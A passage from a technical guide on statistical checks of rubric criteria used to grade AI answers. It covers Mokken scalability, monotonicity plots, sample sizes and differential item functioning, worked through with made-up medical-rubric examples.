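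Partial credit requires weighted errors. Each criterion splits into steps, such as "at least partial" and "full", and the analyst ranks the steps of both criteria by how many answers reach them. Suppose 90% of answers get at least partial credit on A, 70% at least partial on B, 50% full on A and 30% full on B. An answer with nothing on A and partial credit on B has reached B's first step after missing one easier step, so the error has a weight of 1. An answer with nothing on A and full credit on B has missed one easier step before B's first and two before B's second, for a weight of 3. The formula for H stays the same, with weighted counts in place of plain ones. (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, replace the covariance with the best-fitting curve that never falls.)

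### Thresholds and sampling error

By convention, an H of at least 0.5 indicates a strong scale, 0.4 to 0.5 a medium one and 0.3 to 0.4 a weak one. Below 0.3, analysts consider the items unscalable. The model itself requires only that H not be negative, so a criterion at 0.15 can satisfy every assumption. Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen, in *The Mokken Scale*, call the lower bound of 0.3 "in a sense arbitrary" and compare it to choosing a significance level. Wind adds that the conventions grew out of scales for attitudes and development, and may not mean the same thing on achievement tests, especially when raters do the marking. Rubrics seem even further from the original use, because attitude questionnaires often restate one idea in several ways, while a rubric's author tries not to ask for the same thing twice.

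Sampling error matters more than the exact threshold. With 200 answers, the H of 0.63 for the pair i and j has a standard error of about 0.11, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.83. Koopman, Zijlstra and colleagues (2020), in *Bias of Two-Level Scalability Coefficients and Their Standard Errors*, repeat the advice to accept a scale as strong only if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.5. By that rule, 200 answers are too few to call an H of 0.63 strong.

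For criterion k the interval is roughly −0.17 to 0.14. This is well below the usual threshold, but it doesn't show whether the criterion contradicts the scaling model or contributes nothing. With 16 answers and the same pass rates, the interval would be about −0.56 to 0.53, which includes values for both a serious violation and a strong criterion. The groups of 8 or 16 answers that reinforcement learning produces for each prompt are therefore too small for this test, unless a developer saves the verdicts from many rounds of training. Even then, the AI model producing the answers changes between rounds. The usual standard errors also assume that the answers are independent draws, but ten answers from each of twenty AI models contain less information than one answer from each of 200.

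### Automated item selection

Mokken also proposed a procedure that uses H to sort items into scales. The analyst chooses a lower bound c, for which most software has a default of 0.3, and the program does the rest:

1. It starts with the pair of criteria that has the highest H, as long as that value is significantly above zero and at least c.
2. It looks for criteria that have a significantly positive H with every criterion already chosen, and whose own coefficient within the enlarged set is at least c. Of these, it adds the one that gives the set the highest overall H.
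3. When no remaining criterion qualifies, it tries to build another scale from the leftovers.
4. Criteria that join no scale are unscalable.

In the example with 200 answers, the program starts with i and j. It then rejects k, whose coefficient with i is negative, and stops. An analyst can also fix the starting set, which Sijtsma and van der Ark call a kernel. For a medical rubric, the kernel might be the few criteria physicians are sure about. The program then evaluates the other criteria by their agreement with those.

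The default bound, c = 0.3, can hide a second latent quality. Sijtsma and van der Ark recommend running the procedure twelve times, raising c from 0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05. As c rises, a single scale should gradually shrink if one quality underlies the items, but split into two or more scales if several do. They tried this on 541 heart patients' answers to a personality questionnaire with seven items on negative emotions and seven on social inhibition. At every bound up to 0.30, the program put 13 of the 14 items into one scale. The two intended scales appeared only at 0.40. A rubric that mixed medical accuracy with tone could behave the same way, and a developer who ran the program only at the default would conclude that the criteria all measured one thing.

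The procedure can also miss a better grouping, because it adds one criterion at a time and keeps those it has chosen. Proposed alternatives include a genetic algorithm that compares whole partitions of the items, although Sijtsma and van der Ark found some of its groupings of the personality items difficult to interpret. The usual version of the procedure also tests only whether a criterion's coefficient is above zero. It compares the estimate with c without a statistical test, so in a small sample some poor criteria will exceed 0.3 by luck.

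The search begins with the two criteria that agree most, which is a problem for rubrics because those two may well be near-duplicates, such as "uses headings" and "divides the answer into sections". The program would then build a scale of tidy formatting and might leave out a criterion about the correct diagnosis. Whether a criterion is unscalable depends on the other criteria and on the answers in the sample. Sijtsma and van der Ark give the example of a calculus item that doesn't fit an arithmetic test but works well in an algebra test.

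### What H mixes together

Roskam and colleagues argue that a coefficient of scalability should depend only on violations of the model, but that H also depends on three things the model does not restrict: how steep the curves are, how far apart the criteria are in difficulty, and how much the answers vary in quality.

We can calculate the size of these effects for two criteria that follow the Rasch model exactly, so both curves rise everywhere. In this example, half of the answers have quality −s and the other half have quality +s.

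| Quality of the two halves | Difficulties of the criteria | H |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.06 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.21 |
| −2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0.58 |
| −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 | 0.38 |

The top three rows use the same criteria, and H rises from "unscalable" to "strong" because the answers differ more in quality. Doubling the discrimination of both criteria in the second row would also raise H from 0.21 to 0.58, so a higher H can mean either sharper criteria or more varied answers. The last row has the same answer quality as the second, but one criterion is easy and the other hard, so fewer errors are expected by chance. If all the answers had the same quality, H would be zero for any criteria that satisfy the model.

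This matters when a developer monitors a rubric during training. As a model learns, its answers to a prompt may become more alike, which would lower the coefficients of all the criteria even if none of them had become faulty. Comparing a criterion's H with those of the other criteria on the same answers is more informative than comparing it with its own earlier value, though differences in difficulty still affect the comparison.

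The total score can be a good measure even when H is low. Suppose a rubric has twelve criteria like those in the second row of the table. Every pair has an H of 0.21, so the whole rubric would fail the conventional rule. But the worse answers pass 3.2 criteria on average and the better ones 8.8, and only about 2% of the worse answers pass more than half. Roskam and colleagues make the general point that many nearly equivalent items can measure people reliably while H stays low.

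Sijtsma and van der Ark defend H as a measure of how useful an item is for ordering people in a particular population. A model can fit perfectly even when some of its curves are almost flat, and items with flat curves do little to put people in order. Analysts therefore need a measure of usefulness, and it has to depend on the population. This is a good reason to report H, but not to treat it as a test of monotonicity. The critics' argument on that point is decisive, because usefulness and monotonicity can each occur without the other.

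### Low values without a fault, high values with one

A criterion can have a low H even if its curve rises with answer quality, as the model requires. If its pass rate rises only from 40% among poor answers to 60% among good ones, it produces many Guttman errors. When poor and good answers are equally common, two such criteria have an H of 0.04. In *The Slovak Revised Dyadic Adjustment Scale*, a study of a questionnaire about relationships, the question about how often partners work together on a project had an H of only 0.208. Yet a separate check found no significant violation of monotonicity for it or for any of the other 13 questions. Answers to that question may depend on much besides the quality of the relationship, such as whether the couple has any projects.

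For rubrics, a low value could have several other causes. The grader may apply the criterion inconsistently. The criterion may measure a different quality from the rest, as courtesy might in a rubric about diagnosis. Almost every answer may pass it, so very few errors are possible and the estimate is unstable. Or its pass rate may rise and then fall as answers improve. The coefficient is an average over all the answers, so it does not show which cause applies, and someone has to read the answers that produced the errors. For k, those are the 33 that list causes without the emergency advice and the 38 that name the tablet without listing causes. If the 38 are mostly excellent answers, the problem is with the criterion.

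A criterion that does not fit the scale can also pass, which is the more dangerous mistake because nobody investigates a criterion that passes. Among the three swollen-lip criteria in the previous section, the pass rate for the list of causes peaked at 70% for middling answers and fell to 30% for excellent ones. If weak, middling and excellent answers are equally common, this criterion's H is 0.13, which would attract attention. If only one answer in fifty is excellent and the rest are split equally between weak and middling, its H is 0.39. All three pairs of criteria then have positive coefficients, each criterion's H exceeds 0.3, and the set meets Mokken's definition of a scale. The automated procedure would accept the criterion that penalises the best answers, and a larger sample would only make the result look more certain.

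Sijtsma and van der Ark warn that large violations of monotonicity tend to lower a criterion's H, but a steep curve with a smaller dip can stay above the bound. In *Mokken scale analysis as time goes by*, Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark (2011) state that positive H values alone do not justify ordering people by their totals, and that analysts must check monotonicity separately. They also show that analysts cannot tell from H whether curves cross, using a pair that crosses and a pair that does not, both with an H of 0.40.

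Some published work still confuses scalability with monotonicity. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) surveyed 386 people about their reliance on chatbots. Under the heading "Monotonicity check", they report no violations, but the figures they give are H coefficients, from 0.42 to 0.64, which they compare with the threshold of 0.30. These coefficients are evidence that the questions discriminate well among the people surveyed, but scores on a question could still dip at levels of reliance that few respondents had.

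### Several graders for each answer

When several graders mark the same answer, there are two ways to count Guttman errors. In a within-grader error, one grader fails the answer on the easier criterion and passes it on the harder one. In a between-grader error, one grader fails the answer on the easier criterion and a different grader passes it on the harder one. The statistician Tom Snijders introduced separate coefficients for the two counts in 2001. Both use the formula from before, with the same expected errors:

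H_within = 1 − (within-grader errors) / (expected errors)

H_between = 1 − (between-grader errors) / (expected errors)

Suppose two graders mark the 200 answers, with the same pass rates as before. Each grader's verdicts on the pair i and j contain 9 errors, so H_within is 0.63. Combining one grader's verdict on i with the other's verdict on j gives 15 errors on average, so H_between is 1 − 15/24 = 0.38. The ratio of H_between to H_within is 0.6.

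In Snijders's model, a grader sees an answer of quality θ as if its quality were θ + δ, where δ is a deviation specific to that grader and answer and averages zero. The same deviation affects all of a grader's verdicts on an answer, so they agree more with one another than with another grader's verdicts. When the deviations are small, the ratio of H_between to H_within is close to 1, and one or two graders are enough. When the ratio is close to 0, the verdicts depend almost entirely on who did the marking, and Koopman and colleagues consider it senseless to rank the answers. Snijders suggested that H_within should be at least 0.2 and H_between at least 0.1, both for each criterion and for the whole set. He considered a ratio of 0.3 reasonable and 0.6 excellent. His bounds are lower than Mokken's because averaging over several graders makes up for weaker criteria.

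This comparison helps detect the halo effect, which makes within-grader errors rare and so raises H_within. A grader with a different impression will not reproduce the pattern, so H_between stays lower. The comparison cannot detect a bias that the graders share. If three language models all prefer long answers, for example, both coefficients rise. Three runs of the same model are an even weaker test, because a ratio of H_between to H_within near 1 would mostly show that the model repeats its own grades.

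Koopman and colleagues simulated such data to test the accuracy of the estimates. The estimated coefficients were unbiased in every condition. The delta method, an analytical approximation, estimated standard errors well, apart from some bias when there were few items or unequal numbers of raters. The cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples subjects together with all their ratings, gave standard errors that were too small.

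These results assume that each subject has its own raters, as when pupils rate their own teacher. With rubric graders, the same two or three models usually mark every answer. A strict model is then strict on all 200 answers, which makes the verdicts on different answers dependent and could make the standard errors misleading. Like the ordinary coefficients, the two-level ones average over all levels of quality, which is their main limitation. *Evaluating Model Fit in Two-Level Mokken Scale Analysis* (Koopman, Zijlstra and Van der Ark, 2023) describes separate procedures for checking whether the model fits.

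## Plotting each criterion's pass rate against the rest score

A plot of a criterion's pass rate against the rest score can show where on the quality scale the criterion goes wrong. A scalability coefficient cannot, because it averages over all levels of quality. Under the monotone homogeneity model, the plotted line never falls, apart from sampling error. If it does fall, the analyst can see whether it falls among poor answers or excellent ones.

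### The procedure

The check starts from a table of recoded verdicts, in which 1 is always the good outcome. For each criterion, the analyst then takes these steps:

1. Calculate every answer's rest score by counting its passes on all the other criteria. The points play no part.
2. Merge neighbouring rest scores until each group contains enough answers for a stable pass rate.
3. Plot each group's pass rate on the criterion, with a confidence interval around it.
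4. Compare each group with every higher group, and note any drop above a minimum size.
5. Test each of these drops with a one-sided z test. The null hypothesis is that both groups have the same pass rate, and the alternative is that the higher group has a lower one.

Step 1 uses the rest score instead of the full total to avoid the false dips that Junker and Sijtsma described. Tijmstra and colleagues point out that any count that leaves out the tested criterion would work. A developer could count only the criteria that physicians trust, or use an outside rating. If the other criteria are good, the full rest score ranks answers more reliably than a shorter count.

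The group size in step 2 is a compromise, because small groups give noisy pass rates and large ones can hide a fall in the pass rate by averaging over it. *Conducts Mokken Scale Analysis* (van der Ark and Koopman, 2023), the manual for the R package mokken, lists the default minimum sizes. Each group must contain at least a tenth of the answers when there are 500 or more, a fifth when there are 250 to 499, and a third or 50, whichever is larger, when there are fewer than 250. By default the package also ignores drops smaller than 0.03.

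For criteria with partial credit, the analyst repeats the check at each threshold, plotting the share of answers with at least partial credit and then the share with full credit. A significant drop at one threshold does not necessarily make the criterion unusable. In the personality questionnaire for heart patients, Sijtsma and van der Ark found such a drop at one threshold of the item about feeling inhibited in company, but the curve for the item's average score hardly changed.

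### A pass rate that rises and then falls

The swollen-lip rubric has five criteria, so the rest score for "lists several possible causes" runs from 0 to 4. Suppose a grader has marked 200 answers, 40 at each rest score. From the lowest rest score to the highest, the pass rates on the list of causes are 0.20, 0.45, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.35. (These numbers are again made up.)

The covariance between the verdict and the rest score is +0.08, and the correlation is about 0.11, so a check that looks only for negative associations would pass the criterion. The criterion's H is about 0.1, depending on how often answers pass the other four criteria. This value is low, but it does not show the cause.

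The plot shows what is wrong. Four of the ten possible comparisons between groups are drops:

| Rest scores compared | Pass rates | Drop | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.70 and 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.55 and 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.70 and 0.35 | 0.35 | 3.1 |

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a drop is significant if its z exceeds 1.64, so the last two drops are significant. The evidence for the drop from 2 to 4 is much stronger than for either of the smaller steps within it. Wind describes tests of adjacent groups only, and the largest z from those tests here would be 1.8. Comparing all pairs of groups is better at detecting a gradual decline.

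The package's default settings would have missed the fall. With 200 answers, the default minimum group size is 67, which allows only two groups. The software would merge rest scores 0 and 1 into one group and 2, 3 and 4 into the other, and the pass rate would rise from 0.33 to 0.53. To get five groups, the analyst has to set the minimum to 40 by hand. That is slightly below the minimum of 50 implied by a rule of thumb that Wind passes on, which says no single respondent should make up more than 2% of a group.

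Crișan, Tendeiro and Meijer (2022), in *The Crit coefficient in Mokken scale analysis*, repeat the usual advice to try several minimum group sizes and to draw no strong conclusion if the results differ substantially. That advice is sensible when the differences come from noise, but here they arise because larger groups average over the peak, so the analyst should trust the finer grouping.

### The Crit coefficient

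The mokken package also condenses the violations for each criterion into one number, called Crit. Write v for the number of drops, c for the number of comparisons, S for the sum of the drops and s for the number of significant ones. Then

Crit = 50 × (0.30 − H) + √v + 100 × v/c + 100 × (largest drop) + 10 × √S + 1000 × S/c + 5 × (largest z) + 10 × √s + 100 × s/c

By the usual rule, a Crit value above 80 casts serious doubt on the item, a value between 40 and 80 is unclear, and a value below 40 is not strong evidence of misfit. In the example, v is 4, c is 10, S is 0.80 and s is 2, so Crit is about 226. The term 1000 × S/c accounts for more than a third of that.

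The value of 226 is hard to interpret. Crișan and colleagues note that the weights have no clear basis and that the thresholds come from a limited set of real data. The formula counts a single hump several times, because the number, share, sum and size of the drops all come from the same bend in the curve. It also adds a penalty for low H, which a weak criterion can incur even if it is monotone.

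Crișan and colleagues tested Crit on simulated tests of ten pass/fail items, using the threshold of 80. When one item had a curve that rose and then fell, Crit flagged it in 5% of samples of 100 people and 99% of samples of 500. They attribute the low rate at 100 mainly to the default grouping, which allows at most two groups at that sample size. For another curve shape, which they call quadratic, the detection rate never exceeded about 12%, even with 1,000 people. Checking whether an item had any significant drop worked about as well as Crit in most conditions, and its result is easier to explain.

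One of their results is relevant to pitfalls that have not been recoded. When three of the ten items had reversed curves, Crit found nearly all of them in samples of 500 and wrongly flagged under 2% of the sound items. When five were reversed, it flagged about 80% of both the reversed and the sound items. With equal numbers of items pointing each way, the rest score has no overall direction, so the check cannot identify which half of the rubric is reversed.

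### Isotonic, kernel and logistic curves

An analyst can fit a curve to all the groups instead of testing pairs of them. The table compares three ways to fit this curve for the list of causes.

| Rest score | Observed | Isotonic | Kernel | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
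| 4 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Isotonic regression finds the never-decreasing sequence of pass rates closest to the observed ones. It moves up the rest-score scale and averages neighbouring groups whenever the second has a lower rate than the first. With observed rates of 0.20, 0.45, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.35, it leaves the first two alone and pools 0.70 and 0.55 into 0.625. The last rate, 0.35, is lower than that, so it pools all three at 0.53. The fitted curve can't decrease, so a fall shows only in the gap between the curve and the observed rates. A flat stretch that pools rates as different as these is a warning that the pass rate may fall as the rest score rises.

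Tijmstra, Hessen and colleagues (2013) turn that distance into a test in *Testing Manifest Monotonicity Using Order-Constrained Statistical Inference*. They compare the likelihood of the data under the best non-falling curve with the likelihood under no constraint, and find the p-value by simulation. In the example, twice the difference in log-likelihood is 10.1, and the p-value is about 0.02. The largest drop, with a z of 3.1, had a p-value of 0.001, but that figure doesn't account for choosing the largest of several drops. The likelihood-ratio test does, because it assesses the whole ordering at once.

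Kernel smoothing lets the curve rise or fall. The estimate at each rest score is a weighted average of all the verdicts, with more weight on those at nearby rest scores. The bandwidth sets how fast the weights decline with distance. The table uses a bell-shaped kernel with a bandwidth of 1. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the curve peaks at 0.66 and ends at 0.37, close to the data. With a bandwidth of 2, it climbs from 0.42 to 0.49, and the fall at the end shrinks to half a percentage point. *KernSmoothIRT* (Mazza, Punzo and McGuire, 2014), an R package for such curves, can choose the bandwidth by cross-validation, picking the value that best predicts verdicts left out of the fit. A curve with a narrower bandwidth is still worth plotting as well. Kernel curves work best with long rubrics, where the rest score takes many values and grouping them would lose information.

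The fitted logistic curve has a slope of 0.16 per point of rest score (standard error 0.10), so the criterion looks merely weak. But the curve predicts a pass rate of 0.53 for the best answers, its highest prediction for any of the five groups, while their observed rate is 0.35.

### A fall at the top

A developer who only wants to discard the worst answers can still use this criterion. If one answer has a rest score of 0 and another has 2, the probability that only the better one lists several causes is 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%, and the probability that only the worse one does is 6%. But when the rest scores are 2 and 4, only the worse answer passes in about 46% of pairs, and only the better one passes in about 10%.

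Selection and training both concentrate on high-scoring answers, where the criterion's pass rate falls as the rest score rises. If a developer generates many answers and keeps the best, the final choice is among answers near the top. In reinforcement learning, answers start out spread over the whole scale and move up as the model improves. In the example, the covariance between the verdict and the rest score is +0.08 overall but −0.12 among the three highest groups. The criterion would therefore help early in training and later reward the model for getting worse.

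Tijmstra and colleagues allow for this pattern with a "ceiling" hypothesis, under which an item's pass rate rises up to some score and may do anything above it. They suggest that such an item may be acceptable in a test meant to separate people at the low end. Their own data, from 773 Dutch pupils, showed the opposite problem in two of eleven reading questions, where pass rates fell as scores rose among low scorers. This may be because some wrong options in the multiple-choice format did not work for weak readers. A fall among low scorers would do less damage in a rubric used to pick the best answers.

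The check works least well at the top of the scale. Suppose 100 of 5,000 answers are excellent and pass a criterion 30% of the time, while the good answers just below them pass it 60% of the time. The default minimum group size for this sample is 500, so even if the rest score ranked the answers perfectly, the top group would include 400 merely good answers and have a pass rate of 54%. The expected z for the drop would then be about 1.9. With a minimum of 100, the top group would contain only the excellent answers, and the expected z would be above 4. Collecting more data under the default does not fix this, because the minimum grows with the sample. When Crișan and colleagues applied the check to a health questionnaire with 18,444 respondents, they had only four groups. It is better to add answers from the strongest available models, or from experts, and to set the group size so that these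 answers are not merged with the rest.

In some methods, very small groups can make a criterion's pass rate appear to fall when it doesn't. The Bayesian procedure that Tijmstra and colleagues propose starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which pulls estimates for small groups towards one half. If the top group has two answers and both pass, its estimated rate is 3/4. If the next group down is at 95%, the curve appears to fall at the top even though both answers in the top group passed.

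### How many answers the check needs

The number of answers required depends mostly on the size of the drop. For true pass rates p and q, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about

n = 6.2 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

answers in each group.

| True pass rates | Answers per group |
|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.35 | 22 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 75 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 300 |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 1,200 |

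With five equal groups, detecting a drop in pass rate from 0.60 to 0.50 takes about 1,500 answers, or 300 per group. With 40 answers per group, the drop would have to be about 27 percentage points to be detected.

The best-known sample size recommendation for Mokken analysis is for sorting items into scales. In *Minimum sample size requirements for Mokken scale analysis*, Straat, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2014) found that the automated selection procedure needs 250 to 500 people to misplace no more than 5% of items when the items are good, and 1,250 to 1,750 when they are poor. A sample large enough for this may still be too small to reveal a dip in a criterion's pass rate.

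Bayes factors make better use of small samples. Tijmstra and colleagues treat all orderings of the pass rates as equally likely before seeing data, so with five groups the rising order has a prior probability of 1/120. Given the verdicts on the list of causes, its probability falls to roughly 1 in 10,000. The Bayes factor for the rising order against all other orderings combined is therefore about 0.01, well below the 1/20 threshold for strong evidence against a rising curve.

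In their simulations, one item had a curve that fell over part of its range. With 200 test takers, the Bayes factor gave strong evidence against monotonicity in 90% to 98% of samples, depending on the length of the test, while the likelihood-ratio test rejected monotonicity in 55% to 65%. But the Bayes factor also gave more false alarms. For an item whose curve barely rose, it wrongly gave strong evidence of a fall in 11% to 20% of samples of that size. This tradeoff seems good when a person will read the flagged criteria, but the Bayes factor would be a poor basis for deleting criteria automatically.

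A faulty criterion also distorts the rest scores of the others, so the advice to remove criteria one at a time, worst first, applies here too. In the Dutch reading test, Tijmstra and colleagues compared a curve that never falls with one that may dip between neighbouring scores. The data supported the curve that never falls for only three of the eleven questions. After they removed the two faulty questions, the data supported it for seven of the remaining nine.

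### Rubrics written for a single prompt

Many rubric criteria apply to only one prompt, so each prompt needs its own sample of answers. Collecting 1,500 answers to each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would mean 7.5 million answers and, at a dozen criteria per conversation, around 90 million verdicts. Nobody is likely to do this just to check the criteria, but it is feasible for a few important prompts. The answers should come from many different models so that they cover the whole range of quality.

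If several answers come from the same model, the evidence for a drop is weaker than its z suggests. Suppose each group of 40 in the example contains ten answers from each of four models, and verdicts on answers from the same model have a pairwise correlation of 0.1. The variance of a group's pass rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as for independent answers, and the z of 3.1 falls to 2.3. At a correlation of 0.3, it falls to 1.6 and is no longer significant. The loss is smaller if each model's answers are spread over several groups, because a model's effect on the verdicts then partly cancels out when the groups are compared. Clustered standard errors, which treat the model as the unit of sampling, account for both the correlation and the spread, but they are unreliable with only a handful of models.

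The mokken package can also run the check both for individual answers and for the clusters they belong to. When the clusters are models, the cluster-level check tests whether better models pass the criterion more often. Koopman and colleagues found that this version detected violations of monotonicity satisfactorily but that its significance test lacked power. A visible drop in pass rate between groups of models is therefore worth examining even when it isn't significant.

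Sharing criteria across prompts is cheaper. "Lists several possible causes" could apply to hundreds of medical questions, and with eight answers to each of 150 prompts, a developer could form four groups of 300. The grouping has to use an answer's rank within its own prompt, because raw rest scores from different rubrics aren't comparable. For example, take a criterion whose pass rate rises with the rest score on both of two prompts:

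| Rest score | Prompt with a hard rubric | Prompt with an easy rubric | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | no answers | 70% |
| Middle | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| High | no answers | 40% | 40% |

If the middle row has equally many answers from each prompt, the pooled pass rate falls from 70% to 40%, even though it doesn't fall within either prompt. Comparing answers only within prompts and then averaging the differences avoids this error, but the average can still hide real variation between types of prompt. For example, a list of causes is unhelpful when one cause is obvious but may be right when none stands out, so the curve might look flat when both types are pooled. Detecting this would require sorting the prompts by type before running the check.

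The remaining difficulty is that running many significance tests produces false alarms. With five groups, a criterion whose true curve is flat has more than a one-in-five chance of showing at least one drop that is significant at the 5% level. False alarms are much rarer when the true curves rise. In Crișan and colleagues' simulations of sound tests, fewer than one item in a thousand had a significant drop. But a real rubric may well contain several nearly flat criteria.

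A rubric of twelve criteria with ten comparisons each gives 120 tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 120 and raises the required z to 3.34. The list of causes, with a z of 3.1, would no longer count as a violation, and detecting a drop in pass rate from 0.60 to 0.50 would take about 860 answers per group instead of 300. Deciding in advance to compare only the middle group with the top one helps, because it leaves one test per criterion and a required z of 2.64. An analyst who doesn't know beforehand where the peak is can look for it in half of the answers and test for the drop in the other half.

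For a whole benchmark, with perhaps 60,000 criteria, controlling the false discovery rate is more practical. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged criteria, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.10 × k/60,000, where k is its position in the list, and flags every criterion up to that point. This keeps the expected share of false alarms to about 10%, which is tolerable if a physician will read each flagged criterion before anyone removes it.

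## Differential item functioning: equal quality, different verdicts

A plot of pass rate against rest score combines all answers with similar rest scores, regardless of their source, so it can hide differences in how a grader treats answers from different sources. For example, a grader might pass answers from its own model family more often than equally good answers from other families. If the pass rate rises with quality in both groups, the criterion will still pass the monotonicity check, even though its verdicts depend partly on which family wrote the answer.

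A criterion has what psychometricians call differential item functioning (DIF) if answers of equal latent quality but from different groups have different chances of passing it. In educational testing, the groups are people, such as native and non-native speakers. For a rubric grader, the groups are kinds of answers, which may differ in length, language, or whether they come from the grader's own model family.

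### Unequal pass rates without DIF

Two groups can have different pass rates simply because one contains better answers. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of the methods, calls this real difference "impact", the standard term.

For example, 20% of low-quality answers, 50% of medium ones and 80% of high-quality ones might pass a criterion, regardless of which family wrote them. If one family has 50 answers at each level and another has 10 low, 40 medium and 100 high, their overall pass rates are 50% and 68%. The whole gap is impact, because it comes from the difference in answer quality. To find DIF, an analyst has to compare answers of the same quality.

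### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The oldest common method does this one quality level at a time. Here are made-up verdicts on one criterion, with 50 answers per group at each level:

| Quality | Other-family passes | Own-family passes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Medium | 25 | 35 | 0.43 |
| High | 40 | 45 | 0.44 |

The overall pass rates are 50% and 67%, nearly the same as before, but the groups now have the same mix of quality, so the gap is DIF.

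The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the levels into one odds ratio. At level k, let A and B be the passes and fails of the other-family answers, C and D the passes and fails of the own-family answers, and N the total number of answers. Then

α = (sum of A × D / N over the levels) / (sum of B × C / N over the levels)

The numerator is (10 × 30 + 25 × 15 + 40 × 5) / 100 = 8.75. The denominator is (40 × 20 + 25 × 35 + 10 × 45) / 100 = 21.25. So α is 8.75 / 21.25, or about 0.41. At equal quality, the odds of passing for an other-family answer are 0.41 times the odds for an own-family answer.

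The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs large American examinations, converts this ratio to a scale called delta:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(α)

Here Δ is about +2.1, where a positive value favours the grader's own family. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the usual categories: an absolute value below 1 is negligible, 1 to 1.5 is moderate, and 1.5 or more is large. At 1.5, if half of the answers in one group pass, about 65% of equally good answers in the favoured group do. In the example, the pass rates at medium quality are 50% and 70%.

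The matching significance test compares the 75 observed other-family passes with the 15 + 30 + 42.5 = 87.5 expected if group made no difference. This gives a chi-square of 9.9 and a p-value of about 0.002. But the 95% confidence interval for Δ is wide, from about 0.8 to 3.3. ETS calls DIF large only if Δ is also significantly above 1, and this criterion barely qualifies, with a z of 1.69 against the required 1.64. So 300 answers are only just enough to classify a gap of up to 20 percentage points as large. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the ETS rule often misses DIF even in large samples. Small samples also produce false positives, and in simulations by Cichrová and colleagues with 200 or fewer test takers, about 4% of the items without DIF wrongly came out as having a large amount.

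A large Δ can come from the answers rather than the grader. For example, one family of models may habitually add emergency advice to its medical answers, including the mediocre ones. Its answers would then meet that criterion more often than other answers of the same overall quality, and a careful physician's verdicts would show the same odds ratio. Telling the two explanations apart requires either gold labels for the criterion or an unrelated grader's verdicts on the same 300 answers. If the second grader's odds ratio is near 1, the gap probably comes from the first grader. If it is also near 0.41, the gap probably comes from the answers, unless both graders have the same bias.

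### Logistic regression and curves that cross

The Mantel-Haenszel ratio works best when the gap between the groups, measured in log-odds, is about the same at every level of quality. This is uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF the gap changes with quality, and it may even reverse. Logistic regression can test for both:

log-odds of a pass = β0 + β1 × Q + β2 × G + β3 × Q × G

Q is quality, and G is 1 for own-family answers and 0 for the others. The coefficient β2 measures uniform DIF, and the interaction coefficient β3 measures non-uniform DIF. Fitting the model to the example without the interaction, with the three levels of quality coded as −1, 0 and 1, gives β2 = 0.89. Multiplying by 2.35 again gives +2.1 on the ETS scale. Adding the interaction gives β3 = −0.09 with a standard error of 0.36, so there is no sign that the gap varies with quality.

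The interaction matters more for monotonicity. Take "lists several possible causes" again, with short and long answers as the groups and 50 answers in each cell:

| Quality | Short answers | Long answers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| High | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Among short answers, the poor ones have hardly any medical content, while the good ones name the tablet and an alternative or two. Among long answers, the poor ones list everything that can make a lip swell, while the good ones mostly discuss the tablet. When short and long answers are pooled, the pass rate rises gently, so the ordinary rest-score plot would show nothing wrong.

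The Mantel-Haenszel ratio also misses the problem, because the gap at low quality partly cancels the reverse gap at high quality. The ratio is 0.71, or a Δ of +0.8, which counts as negligible. The logistic model detects the problem easily, with an interaction of −2.3 and a standard error of 0.34. A model trained with this criterion would learn different things depending on how long its answers already were.

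A significant interaction is only a reason to look further. Wallin and Huang note that under non-uniform DIF, both curves may rise, one more steeply than the other, without crossing in the relevant range. Because it is logistic, the model can also miss a pass rate that rises and then falls among long answers only. Separate rest-score plots for the two groups would show both problems, but each plot would have only half the sample.

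For logistic regression, software often reports effect size as the improvement in Nagelkerke's R², a measure of fit, when the group terms are added. Cichrová and colleagues found that a common pair of cut-offs, 0.035 and 0.07, put only 27% of simulated items with uniform DIF in the right category. Their replacements, 0.010 and 0.021, raised this to 63%. For non-uniform DIF, they advise against using any of the effect size measures with fewer than 500 test takers.

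### When the matching score has the same bias

In these examples the quality of each answer was known. In practice, analysts usually match answers on their total or rest score, which comes from the same grader.

Suppose the grader in the own-family example is also lenient to its own family on the other criteria, so that 30 of the 50 low-quality own-family answers get a medium score and 30 of the 50 medium-quality ones get a high score. The analyst tests two criteria. One has the DIF from the first table, and the other has none, with pass rates of 20%, 50% and 80% in both groups.

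| Criterion | Δ, matched on true quality | Δ, matched on the biased score |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient to the grader's own family | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Clean | 0 | −1.3 |

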